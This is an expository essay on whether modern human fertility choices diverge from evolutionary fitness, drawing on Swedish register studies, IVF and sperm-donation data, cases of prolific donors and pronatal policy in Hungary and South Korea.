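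Even when people are asked directly, they may adjust their answers to fit the children they already have. When abortion became legal again in Romania, births that women described as unwanted fell much less than births overall. Pop-Eleches takes this as a sign that mothers are reluctant to call a child unwanted after it is born. The villagers' remarks about support in old age may reflect a calculation, but people can also give sensible reasons for a custom they never chose. A woman who wants six children because she has worked out what she will need at seventy would leave the voucher unused, and so would a woman who wants six because everyone she knows has six.

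## Whether small families leave more descendants: New Mexico and Sweden

A Romanian couple who stopped at two children may have been doing what natural selection favours. If two well-fed, well-schooled children would have more children in total than six poor ones, the smaller family leaves more descendants, and wanting one isn't a divergence from fitness. Symons complained that some of his colleagues always looked for a reason why harmful behaviour "might conceivably be more adaptive than it seems". Researchers can at least test this reason by counting grandchildren.

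### Number against quality

The idea comes from the study of birds. In 1954 the British ornithologist David Lack proposed that natural selection has set the number of eggs each species lays at the largest brood the parents can, on average, feed. In an invented example, if 90% of chicks survive in a brood of four, 75% in a brood of six and 50% in a brood of eight, the parents raise an average of 3.6, 4.5 and 4 young. A bird that lays eight eggs therefore has fewer surviving offspring than one that lays six. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and the quality of offspring, where quality means the ability to survive and reproduce.

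In rich countries nearly all children survive, so any benefit of a small family has to appear a generation later. Let $g(n)$ be the number of children that each child from a family of $n$ goes on to have. The parents then have $n\,g(n)$ grandchildren, and one more child increases that total if

$$\frac{g(n)-g(n+1)}{g(n)} < \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A third child therefore adds grandchildren as long as it reduces the average number of children each sibling has by less than a third. For a tenth child, the reduction must be less than a tenth. Evidence that people with many siblings do somewhat worse in life therefore isn't enough to show that small families leave more descendants.

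Small families are most likely to leave more descendants than large ones where children need their parents' wealth to marry. The anthropologist Ruth Mace modelled this for the Gabbra, herders in northern Kenya, where a groom's family has to pay the bride's. In her model, the parents with the most children don't necessarily leave the most descendants. Some researchers thought education might play the same role in industrial societies. But *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* points out that many early papers on the question offered theories of how low fertility could lead to more descendants in the long run, rather than studies of what people did.

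### Men in Albuquerque

Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and other anthropologists published one of the first real tests in 1995, using interviews with men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, a later paper by Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, reports that between 1990 and 1993 they gave short interviews to 7,107 men and longer ones to 1,325 of them.

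The children of men with small families got more education and earned more as adults. But according to the 2016 review *Understanding variation in human fertility*, by Sear, Lawson and colleagues, they were no more likely to survive and had no more children of their own. On these results, a man with six children could expect roughly three times as many grandchildren as a man with two. Ulrich Mueller found much the same in 2001 among US military personnel and German physicians.

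These studies stopped at the men's children, and any benefit of a small family might take longer to appear. Some theorists argued that a small, wealthy family could pass on its advantages for generations until a famine or another crisis killed off the poor. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that researchers who modelled this scenario found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which small families left more descendants. Still, testing the idea requires data on more than two generations.

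### Four generations in Sweden

Sweden has such data because its registers link people to their parents and children. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and identified their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. They excluded people they could not trace and those who later emigrated. The sample was similar to the Swedish population in infant mortality and fertility. Goodman and colleagues considered the Albuquerque sample less reliable, describing it as men approached at service stations, although Kaplan and colleagues call it representative.

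People who grew up in families of one or two children had higher school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more than people from larger families. Their marks were about a third of a standard deviation higher than those of people from families of seven or more. The benefits were greatest in families that were already well off, and some reached the next two generations but weakened with each. The number of children in the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the people born in 1915–1929, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

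Small families brought no such gain in reproduction. People from large families were more likely to die young, but this did not cancel out their other fitness advantages. Among later descendants, coming from a small family did not improve survival to 16, marriage by 40 or the number of children.

Goodman and colleagues also compared the number of children that each person in the cohort had with an estimate of long-term fitness. A simple count of living descendants would not do, because some were past having children and others were still babies. They used

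$$F = \sum_i r_i\,v_i$$

where $r_i$ is the share of genes that descendant $i$ has from the original person, and $v_i$ is the number of further children that descendant can expect at Swedish birth and death rates for 2009. A 25-year-old granddaughter who can expect 1.6 more children, for example, adds $0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.4$. Her mother, at 60, adds nothing.

This estimate rose almost in a straight line with the number of children, without peaking at a medium family size or flattening for the largest families. People in the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

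The number of children alone explained 71% of the variation in estimated fitness, and the number of grandchildren explained 94%. So the number of births is a reasonable guide to fitness in modern Sweden, as the Swiss genealogies suggested it was in earlier centuries.

Counting great-grandchildren would have been less accurate, explaining only 53%, because many of them had not been born by 2009. Descendants of higher-class families tended to have their first child later, so their lines looked smaller than they were. Having children earlier helps a line spread in a growing population, but where families are too small to replace themselves, it may only make the line die out sooner.

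The study covers only people born in one part of Sweden, where the welfare state may make it unusually easy to bring up a large family. Couples with many children may also have passed on a liking for big families, or better health, in which case the straight line overstates what an average couple would have gained from another child. A future catastrophe could still favour the wealthy lineages. But for a couple with two children to have as many descendants as a couple with four, each child would have to leave twice as many, and the Swedish data show no difference near that size.

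### Finland and Iceland

Historical populations give some support to the other side. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to long-term fitness than the one before. They did not find this among landowners.

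That fits Lack's reasoning well, because the families with the least food reached the limit first. But it is a poor fit for modern family planning, because in Sweden the well-off gained the most socially from small families, although they had the least reason to fear that another child would go hungry.

*Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) is harder to reconcile with the Swedish results. Lynch analysed two centuries of Icelandic genealogy and found that each additional sibling reduced a person's lifespan and fitness, though the effect changed over time with conditions. Parents may still have gained by having another child, since the loss for each child could easily be smaller than the limit of $1/(n+1)$.

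Sear and colleagues report that even in societies without modern birth control, the few direct tests found that the women with the most children also had the highest fitness. Most women in those societies may have had fewer children than would have been best for their fitness. Alternatively, the women with the most children may have been healthier or better fed than their neighbours, who would have lost children if they had tried to have as many. In *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) conclude that the trade-off between the number of children and their quality helped to set the upper limits of human reproduction, but explains little of the variation in fertility among women under conditions like those of our ancestors. They think that people began to limit births with this trade-off in mind only during the demographic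 transition.

Some writers still defend the adaptive interpretation. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, describes parents in competitive societies as having fewer children to maximize their children's long-term reproductive success. In the Swedish data, children from smaller families got better school marks but did not have greater long-term reproductive success. On present evidence, small families in rich countries are a real and large divergence from fitness.

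### Where the wish comes from

In 1998 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder sorted evolutionary explanations of low fertility into three groups. One was that small families leave more descendants in the long run, but the Swedish data are evidence against this. The others were that evolved motives no longer promote fitness in modern conditions, and that people learn from one another to want few children.

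Kaplan gives the best-developed version of the misfiring account. Among hunter-gatherers, nearly all wealth is food, which people store in their bodies. A well-fed woman conceives more easily, so a couple who tried to produce as much food as possible would also have had more children, without aiming at any number. Parents also had to teach their children difficult skills such as hunting. They could therefore have evolved a drive to invest in each child until further effort brought little improvement.

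People then began to hold wealth in land and money, which the body doesn't automatically turn into more children. The economy also came to depend on wages and skills, and in such an economy more schooling keeps raising income for much longer than more practice kept raising a hunter's catch. Kaplan and colleagues report that American men who had been to graduate school earned about 2.3 times as much as those with only elementary schooling in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much in 1990. Parents who still invest in each child until further investment stops helping will spend more on each one and can afford fewer of them.

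On this account, wealth and status are proxies that correlated with reproduction for most of human history but no longer do. The account predicts the Albuquerque and Swedish results, where small families brought social success but no more descendants. But Kaplan and colleagues admit that they adjusted their model to fit American data on education and fertility, so those data can't independently test it. The French fertility decline also fits poorly, because Kaplan's account relies on good returns to schooling and on parents' confidence that their children will survive, and the decline began while literacy was low and child mortality still high.

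Drives for wealth don't always reduce births, either. Gert Stulp and Louise Barrett found, in data following the same people over many years, that richer people in modern societies still tend to have more children, especially if they are men. They think much economic behaviour is an attempt to reduce risk, not a misdirected drive for status. Their result doesn't support the idea that small families maximize fitness, though, because rich people can have slightly more children than poor people and still have far fewer than they could afford.

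The rising cost of raising children is part of Kaplan's explanation, but that cost can also rise for other reasons. Paul Turke argued that when families moved away to find work, mothers lost the help of grandparents and other relatives, so parents had to do all the work of raising children themselves or pay someone. Laws against child labour also make children more expensive.

Lawson and Mace (2010), in *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, found that the economic cost of having two children instead of one seemed greatest to the mothers in their sample with low incomes and little education. For every increase beyond two, the cost seemed greatest to relatively wealthy and educated mothers. Richer parents can more easily afford food and clothing, so they are probably counting the tuition and attention that they think a child needs to keep up with other people's children. In a model by Mary Shenk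 and colleagues, parents invest in their children's rank as well as their skills, and competition for rank reduces fertility further, especially where inequality is high.

### Relatives and role models

A couple who move to the city lose free childcare from their relatives and also stop hearing them ask when the next baby is due. Lesley Newson and colleagues argued that, because relatives share genes, selection could have given people a slight tendency to encourage kin to have children more than they encourage friends. Where most conversation is between kin, this encouragement creates a norm of large families. The norm weakens as people spend more time with classmates and colleagues, even if nobody works out that small families are better. Colleran describes a model in which even a weak tendency of this kind, together with natural selection, can keep fertility high in a population where most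 social contacts are relatives.

There is some evidence that relatives influence births. *Family and Fertility* found in a British household survey that mothers of a young child were more likely to have a second if they had more help from relatives and more contact with them, even after accounting for social and economic differences. The survey can't show that encouragement made the difference, however, because a mother who already wants a second child may choose to live near her parents, and a grandmother's babysitting also makes another child easier to raise. Sear (2018), in *Family and fertility*, finds considerable evidence that relatives affect each other's fertility in general. The direction of the effect varies, as Colleran points out, and relatives don't always want more children.

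Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put more weight on prestige. People tend to copy those who are successful, but they can't easily tell which habits led to the success, so they copy many irrelevant ones too. If the local doctor and the schoolteacher have two children each, partly because they spent their twenties studying, the people who admire them may also have two. Copying prestigious people was probably useful for most of human history, when successful people also tended to have large families.

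This explains the spread of small families better than their origin, because most of the models assume that high-status people have fewer children. To explain why they would, Boyd and Richerson argue that competing for prestigious positions takes time away from having children, and that the winners' habits spread because they are more visible than other people. High-status people do have fewer children in some places, as *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports for a group of Chilean women who had finished having children.

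*Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) examines 22 Polish communities where fertility was still high. As average education in a community rose, its families converged on a smaller size. This average had a larger effect on family size than a woman's own schooling did, so a woman who left school early would tend to have fewer children if her neighbours were well educated. Her own earning power can't explain that, and the level of economic modernization didn't explain it either. Imitation could, but the result doesn't show whether she was copying prestigious people or the majority.

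Imitation is also hard to separate from calculation. In her 2016 review, Colleran notes that a successful couple with two children is evidence of what small families can achieve, so copying them may be a sensible economic decision. She suggests treating the beginning, spread and persistence of low fertility as separate problems that may have different causes. The evidence fits that approach fairly well. Changing costs and returns to schooling can explain why some people in an industrial economy first wanted fewer children, and imitation can explain why others followed before their own circumstances had changed much. The influence of relatives is plausible but has the weakest support.

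### Choosing the number and carrying it out

In these accounts, people want their children to do well, or want to live like the people they respect, and planning lets them act on those wishes by preventing births. They need not want fewer descendants, or think about descendants at all. Kaplan and colleagues describe the result as "a consciously determined fertility plan" that couples carry out with birth control.

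How well people carry it out is less clear. According to Sear and colleagues, nearly half of all pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned. Kate Fisher found that British couples in the early twentieth century discussed family size with each other surprisingly little, while Caroline Bledsoe found that couples in the Gambia thought carefully about how to space their births. But Daniel Hruschka and Oskar Burger compared how widely family sizes vary within different countries and found signs that women in low-fertility societies aim for a few particular numbers of children. In high-fertility societies, chance could explain most of the variation between women. People can evidently have many unplanned pregnancies and still end up close to a target, because they have years to avoid another birth.

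The accounts differ in how much they leave to planning. If a couple want two children because everyone they admire has two, they get the number from a norm and use planning only to reach it. In Kaplan's account, parents also use planning to choose the number, by working out how many children they can afford to educate, but they do so to satisfy a drive to invest in children that is much older than schools. Either way, the divergence did not start with planning. It would still shrink a great deal without planning, because a couple who wanted two children and could not plan would probably have several more. It would also shrink if the couple planned just as well but wanted six. The wish and the plan are both necessary, so it makes no sense to divide the missing births between them as if their shares had to add up to 100%.

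Women in low-fertility countries tend to say they want more children than they end up having. Kaplan and colleagues attribute below-replacement fertility in the United States mainly to educated people delaying parenthood. These people still aim for about two children, but they spend years training and finding a suitable partner, and by the time they are ready, some can no longer conceive. Having fewer children than they wanted was a side effect of the education and careers they planned.

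## Fertility treatment and sperm donation

Some couples who delay parenthood find that they can't conceive. In vitro fertilization (IVF) gives them another chance. The woman injects hormones for about ten days so that several eggs ripen at once, and a doctor collects the eggs with a needle. Laboratory staff fertilize them and grow the embryos for a few days. A doctor then transfers one embryo to her womb, and the clinic often freezes the others for later. She finds out whether she is pregnant about two weeks after the transfer.

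Hunger makes eating pleasant, but no evolved drive makes people enjoy the hormone injections used in IVF. Couples accept the cost, time and discomfort because they hope for a child. IVF therefore depends on planning at least as much as contraception does, but the planning leads people towards having offspring.

Plans to have a child through fertility treatment often fail. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) gives a live birth rate of around 30% for each treatment cycle started at age 35, 15% at 40 and 10% at 42. If each cycle had the same chance of success, independent of the others, three cycles would give a 35-year-old a 66% chance of a child and a 40-year-old 39%. Some people continue treatment at much worse odds. *Assisted Reproductive Technology in Japan* (Katagiri, Jwa and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,012 cycles among women aged 45 in 2023, which led to 202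 live births.

### How many births treatment adds

Between 13 and 17 million people had been born through IVF by 2024, according to Lyne. IVF's share of births varies a lot between countries. The figures below come from ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025) for the US, the regulator HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) for the UK, Lyne for Australia, and The Star's *More than one in seven newborns in South Korea* (2026) for South Korea. The Japanese share is Katagiri and colleagues' 85,048 newborns divided by the 727,288 births that *Insured Fertility Care in Japan* gives for the same year.

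| Country | Year | Share of births | Treatments counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2023 | 2.6% | IVF |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | 3.2% | IVF |
| Australia | reported in 2025 | about 6% | IVF |
| Japan | 2023 | 11.7% | IVF |
| South Korea | 2024 | 15.1% | IVF and artificial insemination |

These shares overstate what treatment adds, because some of the couples would have conceived anyway if they had kept trying. Granholm, Cantineau and colleagues (2026), in *Microsimulation reveals that medically assisted reproduction is unlikely to compensate*, estimated what treatment adds for Dutch women born between 1974 and 1984. Their model simulates a million women month by month from age 15 to 55, as they find partners, use contraception, try to conceive and sometimes seek treatment. The researchers ran it once with treatment available and once without.

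Treatment accounted for 3.7% of the births in the model but raised completed cohort fertility by only 2.5%, or 0.043 children per woman (about one extra child for every 23 women). If every eligible woman had taken up treatment, the gain would have been just under 0.06 children per woman. The model covers only couples who live together, so it excludes single women, who can't simply keep trying to conceive without treatment.

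Estimates from other countries are similar. *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility* (Lazzari, Potančoková and colleagues, 2023) reports that most earlier studies in Europe and the United States found a contribution of 2–5%. For Australia, it projects a rise from 2.1% of completed fertility among women born in 1968 to 5.7% among those born in 1986. The real effect is probably smaller, because the projection counts every birth after treatment as a gain. *The influence of the increasing use of assisted reproduction technologies* (Kocourková, Šťastná and Burcin, 2023) estimates that Czechia's total fertility rate in 2020 would have been 1.65 instead of 1.71 without treatment.

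IVF's contribution to births could be smaller still if it encourages people to delay having children. Georgina Chambers, who helped produce the worldwide count, told Lyne that many people wrongly believe IVF can easily solve infertility later. Some of them put off having children until treatment no longer works well. She considers IVF a poor way for governments to raise birth rates, though several fund it partly for that purpose.

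Planning can narrow the gap between behaviour and fitness, but here it does so only slightly. French couples in the eighteenth century used withdrawal to lower their fertility by about one child per woman, more than twenty times the increase the Dutch gained from modern fertility clinics. IVF also partly offsets the effects of earlier plans to delay parenthood.

### A child to raise or genes to pass on

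A couple who want a child and a couple who want to spread their genes might both start IVF. They would behave differently if the woman's eggs turned out to be unusable. A donor's egg would give the first couple what they want, but it would not pass on the woman's genes.

Of about 21,400 British babies born from IVF in 2024, 81% came from the patient's own eggs and her partner's sperm. Another 13% came from her own eggs and donor sperm, often because she was single or had a female partner. About 5% came from donor eggs and a partner's sperm, and 1% from donor embryos or from donor eggs and sperm together. Neither parent passed on any genes to the roughly 200 babies in that last group. A woman in this position who cared only about her genes would do better to pay for her sister's treatment, because a sister's child carries on average a quarter of her genes.

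Saskia Hendriks and colleagues surveyed infertile men and women at Dutch and Belgian clinics in 2017 and found that most patients prefer a child who is genetically theirs. This preference would explain why people usually try their own eggs first. But someone may want a genetic child because they hope for a family resemblance or don't want a third person involved, and neither reason implies wanting as many children as possible.

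Frozen embryos offer a better test. A couple who want no more children can give their spare embryos to another couple, which requires almost nothing of them, and any resulting child carries as many of their genes as the children they are raising. Anne Drapkin Lyerly and Ruth Faden asked about 1,000 American fertility patients with stored embryos what they were likely to do with them. About half said they would probably give embryos to research, and only about a fifth said they would probably give them to another couple. Many parents seem to dislike the idea of their child growing up in a stranger's home, even though this makes very little difference to their evolutionary fitness.

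People who use IVF also tend to stop early. In Italy, IVF contributed 0.036 children per woman to the total fertility rate in 2022, and first children accounted for 0.029 of that, according to *The contribution of medically assisted reproduction to total, age-, and parity-specific fertility*. About four in five IVF births were therefore first births. This is weaker evidence than the spare embryos, because the mothers were nearly 38 on average and some who wanted a second child will have run out of time or money.

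When treatment fails, some couples adopt, and American surveys find that women who have used fertility services are more likely to adopt than other women. Raising an unrelated child takes about as much effort as raising a biological one and spreads none of the adoptive parents' genes. Most couples whose treatment fails don't adopt, but that doesn't show that they wanted to pass on their genes. Adoption can be slow and expensive, agencies turn some applicants away, and many women want to experience pregnancy.

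All this best fits the goal of raising a child, or perhaps two. People would prefer the child to be genetically theirs, but many will do without that if they have to.

### The sperm bank argument

Sperm donation is a much cheaper way for men to spread their genes than IVF. A man who raises two children passes half of his genes to each. If a sperm bank sells his sperm to 75 families and each has one child, he passes half of his genes to each of those 75 children, and other people pay to raise them. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes should be desperate to donate.

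In Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), Scott Alexander argues that evolution gave him a sex drive and not a wish to reproduce. He does want children, but he says this is because he likes them and feels some vague moral obligation, and he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. He considers liking children another proxy, perhaps a more robust one than sex.

In 2022, Nate Soares used a thought experiment to argue that people don't value fitness for its own sake. A surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does more for your fitness. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that anyone who refused would do so because of how many offspring they expected to have. In the debate that followed, one participant pointed out that sperm banks pay donors, although men who wanted to maximize their fitness would pay to donate.

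Sperm donors receive modest payments. A German donor gets €80 per donation and typically donates once a week for six to 18 months, according to DW's *Sperm bank sold man's cancer-linked genes across Europe* (2025), which adds up to about €2,000 to €6,000. The bank sells each straw of sperm for €1,000.

Most men who apply to donate sperm are rejected, but that can't explain why so few apply. DW reports that only a single-digit percentage of applicants pass the medical tests, and customers may then choose other donors. About 800 new sperm donors registered in Britain in 2024, 57% of them through imports from foreign banks, which leaves roughly 340 British men. If banks accept one applicant in twenty, about 7,000 men applied, out of more than ten million of eligible age. British rules allow each donor to help create up to ten families. If ten families would each have one child with his sperm,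 an applicant with a one-in-twenty chance of acceptance could expect about half a child from applying, and few other things he could do in an afternoon would add as much to his fitness.

Another reply is that legal limits make donation less rewarding. Belgium allows six women per donor and Austria three families, while German banks tend to follow a guideline of 15 families. But even three extra children would more than double the fitness of a man who has two. The limits are also easy to evade. The Austrian politician Gudrun Kugler complains in APA-OTS's *Kugler* (2026) that hardly anyone enforces her country's limit, because the data are missing. There is no international database to prevent a man from donating to several banks, and the Berlin bank that DW visited relies on donors to sign a declaration that they haven't sold sperm elsewhere.

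The social drawbacks of donating are a more serious objection. Donors have to abstain from sex before each visit, which is inconvenient for a man who has a partner or is looking for one. His partner may object, and in many countries the children can later find out who he is. A man who broke the rules on a large scale would also risk his reputation. These drawbacks explain well why ordinary men don't donate. But a fitness maximizer would care about them only as far as they reduced his number of descendants, and a man with ten donor-conceived children has more children than most married men, even if he is single and unhappy.

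Natural selection mostly favours genes that increase their share within a population, so a man who obeys donation limits for the sake of the group is pursuing a different goal. Some people defend this restraint as good for fitness because a group whose members all cheated would do worse in the long run, but that argument concerns the group's success rather than the share of his genes within it.

Sperm banks are also too recent for selection to have produced a desire to donate, which is a good explanation of why men lack one. But this supports the argument, because a man who could plan and already had the goal of spreading his genes could work out that donating would serve it, without needing a specific desire to donate.

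### Why some men donate

Sperm donors usually say they donate to help people and to earn money. In 2013 Uschi Van den Broeck and colleagues reviewed studies of donors and found four main motives: altruism, payment, a wish to procreate, and curiosity about their own fertility. Bjørn Bay and colleagues reported a similar mix of altruism and money in surveys of Danish donors over three decades.

Some men donate sperm partly because they want to procreate, so men do sometimes think about passing on their genes. But these donors have other motives too, and they don't usually organize their lives around this one. Surveys may understate the wish to procreate, because wanting to help childless couples is a more respectable answer.

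Donating eggs requires hormone injections and a minor operation, and yields far fewer possible children than donating sperm. Around 1,570 new egg donors registered in Britain in 2024, most of them British, compared with about 340 British sperm donors. If people donated to spread their genes, there should be many more male donors than female ones. Some women donate in return for cheaper treatment of their own, and clinics reject many men, so the numbers don't measure willingness exactly. But they suggest that the number of possible children has little influence on who volunteers.

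Some customers pay more for a donor whose sperm will go to fewer families. EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025) reports that at the European Sperm Bank in Denmark, ten straws from a donor with no family limit cost just over €6,000, while ten from a donor reserved for a single family start at €39,000. A mother's own fitness hardly depends on how many half-siblings her child has, so parents who pay six times as much are presumably thinking of the child.

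### Three men with a hundred children or more

A few men have had very large numbers of children through sperm donation. If any people are fitness maximizers, we should expect to find them among these men.

Donor 7069, whom the bank called Kjeld, began donating in Copenhagen as a student in 2005. The European Sperm Bank sold his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries, and journalists confirmed that at least 197 children were conceived with it. Danish clinics accounted for 99 of the children and Belgian clinics for 53. The Belgian clinics' 53 children were born to 38 families, although Belgium limited each donor to six families. Up to a fifth of his sperm cells carried a mutation in TP53, a gene that protects against tumours. He was healthy and didn't know about the mutation. Some of the children who inherited it have developed cancer, and some have died.

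The bank quarantined the donor's sperm after a first warning in 2020, but a test failed to detect the mutation, and the sperm went back on sale until late 2023. Rudy (2025) reports in *Sperm donor with hidden cancer gene fathers nearly 200 kids, families blindsided* that the bank paid the donor. His own account of his motives has not been published. Nothing suggests that he sought to have many children or knew how many he had. The bank, which aimed to make a profit, did most of the planning that spread his genes.

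Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, did much more of the work himself. In 2017 Dutch gynaecologists found that he had fathered 102 children through 11 clinics, well over the national guideline of 25, and told clinics to stop using him. He kept donating through foreign clinics and to women he met online. In April 2023 a court in The Hague put the total at 550 to 600 children and found that he had misled prospective parents about the number. It banned him from donating to new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each violation. Meijer said he had wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise have children.

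Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, wrote in 2024 that he had been told he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. He said he began donating sperm about fifteen years earlier because a friend couldn't have children, and that the head of a clinic then told him it was his civic duty to donate more. A Moscow clinic has since advertised free IVF with his sperm, paid for by Durov. In 2025 he said that all his children, including those from donation, would share his fortune. No court seems to have objected to his donations.

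Sperm donors are usually paid, and Durov comes closest to reversing this, since he pays for women to use his sperm. But he is a billionaire and could do far more. One billion dollars would pay for about 5,000 surrogate births at $200,000 each. Someone who cared only about spreading his genes would be unlikely to leave that money to his existing children, since nearly all of them will survive without it.

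Meijer is the harder case, because he put years of effort into donating and evaded rules that stood in his way. A man trying to maximize his number of children would behave roughly like this, but so would one who enjoyed being needed or admired, or who found it hard to stop. As with the agent trained in mazes with red doors, different goals can produce the same behaviour. More evidence could help distinguish these goals. A fitness maximizer would be nearly as pleased if his brothers had two more children as if he had one more himself, and he would lose interest in grateful parents if they brought him no more offspring. Nobody has reported anything like that about Meijer.

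All three men have extraordinarily high fitness, at least as measured by births, but that doesn't show what they were trying to do. A student who was paid to donate by a sperm bank has at least 197 children, and nobody knows what his goal was.

Governments have mainly responded with donor registers. European Union rules that take effect in August 2027 will require sperm banks to keep them, but set no cross-border limit on the use of a donor. In November 2025, the European fertility society ESHRE called for an EU-wide limit of 50 families per donor. B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026) reports that ESHRE has since recommended a common limit on children per donor and a shared European register. Austria plans its own register for 2027.

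Another Danish donor with a probably harmful gene variant had 53 children in 39 Belgian families, and his bank had sent sperm to 24 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits*. *Sædbank-skandalen* (Hole, 2026) reports that Norwegian health officials don't know whether clinics there used any of the 81 donors in a separate Danish case that led to a police complaint against a sperm bank. Norway now wants an international limit on families per donor. A determined man could still evade the present limits fairly easily, so men like Meijer are probably rare more for lack of interest than for lack of opportunity.

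### The claim that some people maximize fitness

Shoshannah Tekofsky, a researcher who replied to Soares in 2022, argued that some people do optimize for genetic fitness: they make every major decision with future children in mind, choose partners for their health and parenting, and give up careers that wouldn't fit with a family. She wrote that people can be optimizers without feeling like they are, and can be bad at it. She also thought Soares's use of a surgeon made the choice look worse than it was, arguing that many people would gladly take a pill that made healthy food delicious and unhealthy food disgusting.

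One critic answered that he would take the pill too, but to lose weight and feel better, without thinking about having more children. Tekofsky also described beginning to feel, during her first pregnancy, that she was part of an organism that spans generations. Another critic thought this counted against her, because a fitness maximizer would already have cared about her relatives' children in proportion to the genes they shared, and pregnancy would not have changed her goal. To this critic, a sudden change looked more like an evolved drive to care for a baby.

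She had also mentioned a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm to treat patients. Several doctors have done this, and they did exploit an unusual opportunity to have more children. But a third critic noted that none is known to have spent his considerable income on surrogates or bribed colleagues to use his sperm as well. They had extra children when it was easy and kept their comfortable lives.

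Tekofsky withdrew her claim. She explained that she had used "optimizer" in the everyday sense of someone who tries to do well at something, while Soares meant something stricter.

An imperfect strategist can still be a fitness maximizer in the stricter sense, just as a chess program that loses to a better one is still optimizing only for winning. A man of average intelligence could be a fitness maximizer who had never heard of sperm banks. We could test him by telling him about them. If he immediately gave up casual sex because donating would bring him more children, his goal would be clear. Most of the people Tekofsky described would fail this test because they want to raise their children and see them do well. They also tend to invest heavily in a few children, which in the Swedish data led to better school marks but not to more descendants.

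Some people want children far more than others do, and plan accordingly. Now that people can have sex without having children, those who most want children could become the majority within a few generations, if their children also grow up wanting large families.

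## Pronatal policies and high-fertility communities

Selection would take generations to produce a population that mostly wants large families, and governments with shrinking populations want more births sooner. Many have turned to pronatalism, policy or advocacy meant to raise the number of births. A few religious communities already have five or more children per woman without such policies, mainly because their members marry young and avoid contraception. Comparing these communities with pronatal programmes shows whether people get closer to reproductive fitness by planning for more births or by following a norm that leaves births unplanned.

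### Hungary and South Korea

Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in 2010, aimed to raise Hungary's total fertility rate to 2.1 by 2030, about the rate at which a population replaces itself without immigration, according to OSW's *Hungary's ongoing demographic decline* (2025). Married couples who promised to have children could borrow 10 million forints (about £25,000) interest-free and get subsidized mortgages. Since October 2025, mothers of three or more have been permanently exempt from income tax, which affects about 250,000 women, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán cabinet*. The government estimated that it spent about 5% of GDP on families. Using a narrower definition, the OECD put the figure at 3.1% in 2019, still among the highest in Europe.

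South Korea spent 271.9 trillion won to address its low birth rate between 2006 and 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite warnings of entering a low birthrate society in the 1980s*. A lot of that spending was only loosely connected to births. KED Global reports that nearly half of one year's budget went to housing support. The Asia Business Daily's *Low Birthrate Budget Restructuring Underway for Low- and High-Level* describes an official review, which found that only 2 trillion won went to helping parents combine work and family in 2023, although the reviewers considered such help highly effective.

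The table shows annual fertility rates since 2021. The Hungarian figures come from OSW, Telex's *Number of births in Hungary at lowest since 1949* (2026) and Gaál's *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows* (2026). The South Korean figures come from Lee's *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

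| Year | Hungary | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| 2023 | 1.51 | 0.72 |
| 2024 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| 2026 | 1.29 (January–October) | 0.90 (third quarter) |

Hungary's fertility rate rose by almost 0.4 in the ten years after 2011, when it was 1.23, but has since lost most of that gain. South Korea's rate fell for years while spending grew. It is now rising faster than even the government's optimistic projection, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026).

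### When the delay slows down

As in Romania, some of these changes may reflect when women have children and not how many they eventually have. If women have their first child a little later each year, the annual rate drops, and it recovers when the delay slows down. John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a simple correction in 1998:

$$\text{TFR}' = \frac{\text{TFR}}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is the number of years by which women's average age at childbirth rises each year. Demographers apply the correction separately to first births, second births and so on.

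Lutz, Sobotka and Zeman report in *Evaluating pronatalist policies with TFR brings misleading conclusions* that the average age of Hungarian women at their first birth rose from 25.1 in 2000 to 27.7 in 2010, but only to 28.4 by 2020. The yearly rise, $r$, therefore fell from about 0.26 to 0.07. If the share of women who ever have a child had stayed the same, this alone would have raised the annual rate of first births by a factor of 0.93/0.74, or about 26%. The total fertility rate rose by 27% between 2010 and 2021. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation covers only first births and uses ten-year averages. But Lutz and colleagues also find, using a more robust adjustment, that adjusted fertility in Hungary stayed at about 1.5 to 1.6 throughout the 2010s.

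They add that the number of children women had by age 40 kept falling among those born in the 1960s and 1970s. This is weak evidence against Orbán's policies, since nearly all of these women were over 30 when the policies began. Women born around 1990 had much more time to respond, but will not finish having children until the 2030s. The Czech Republic is a better comparison. Its fertility rose and fell similarly without such extensive measures, according to the BBC's *What one country's experiment says about attempts to boost birth rates*.

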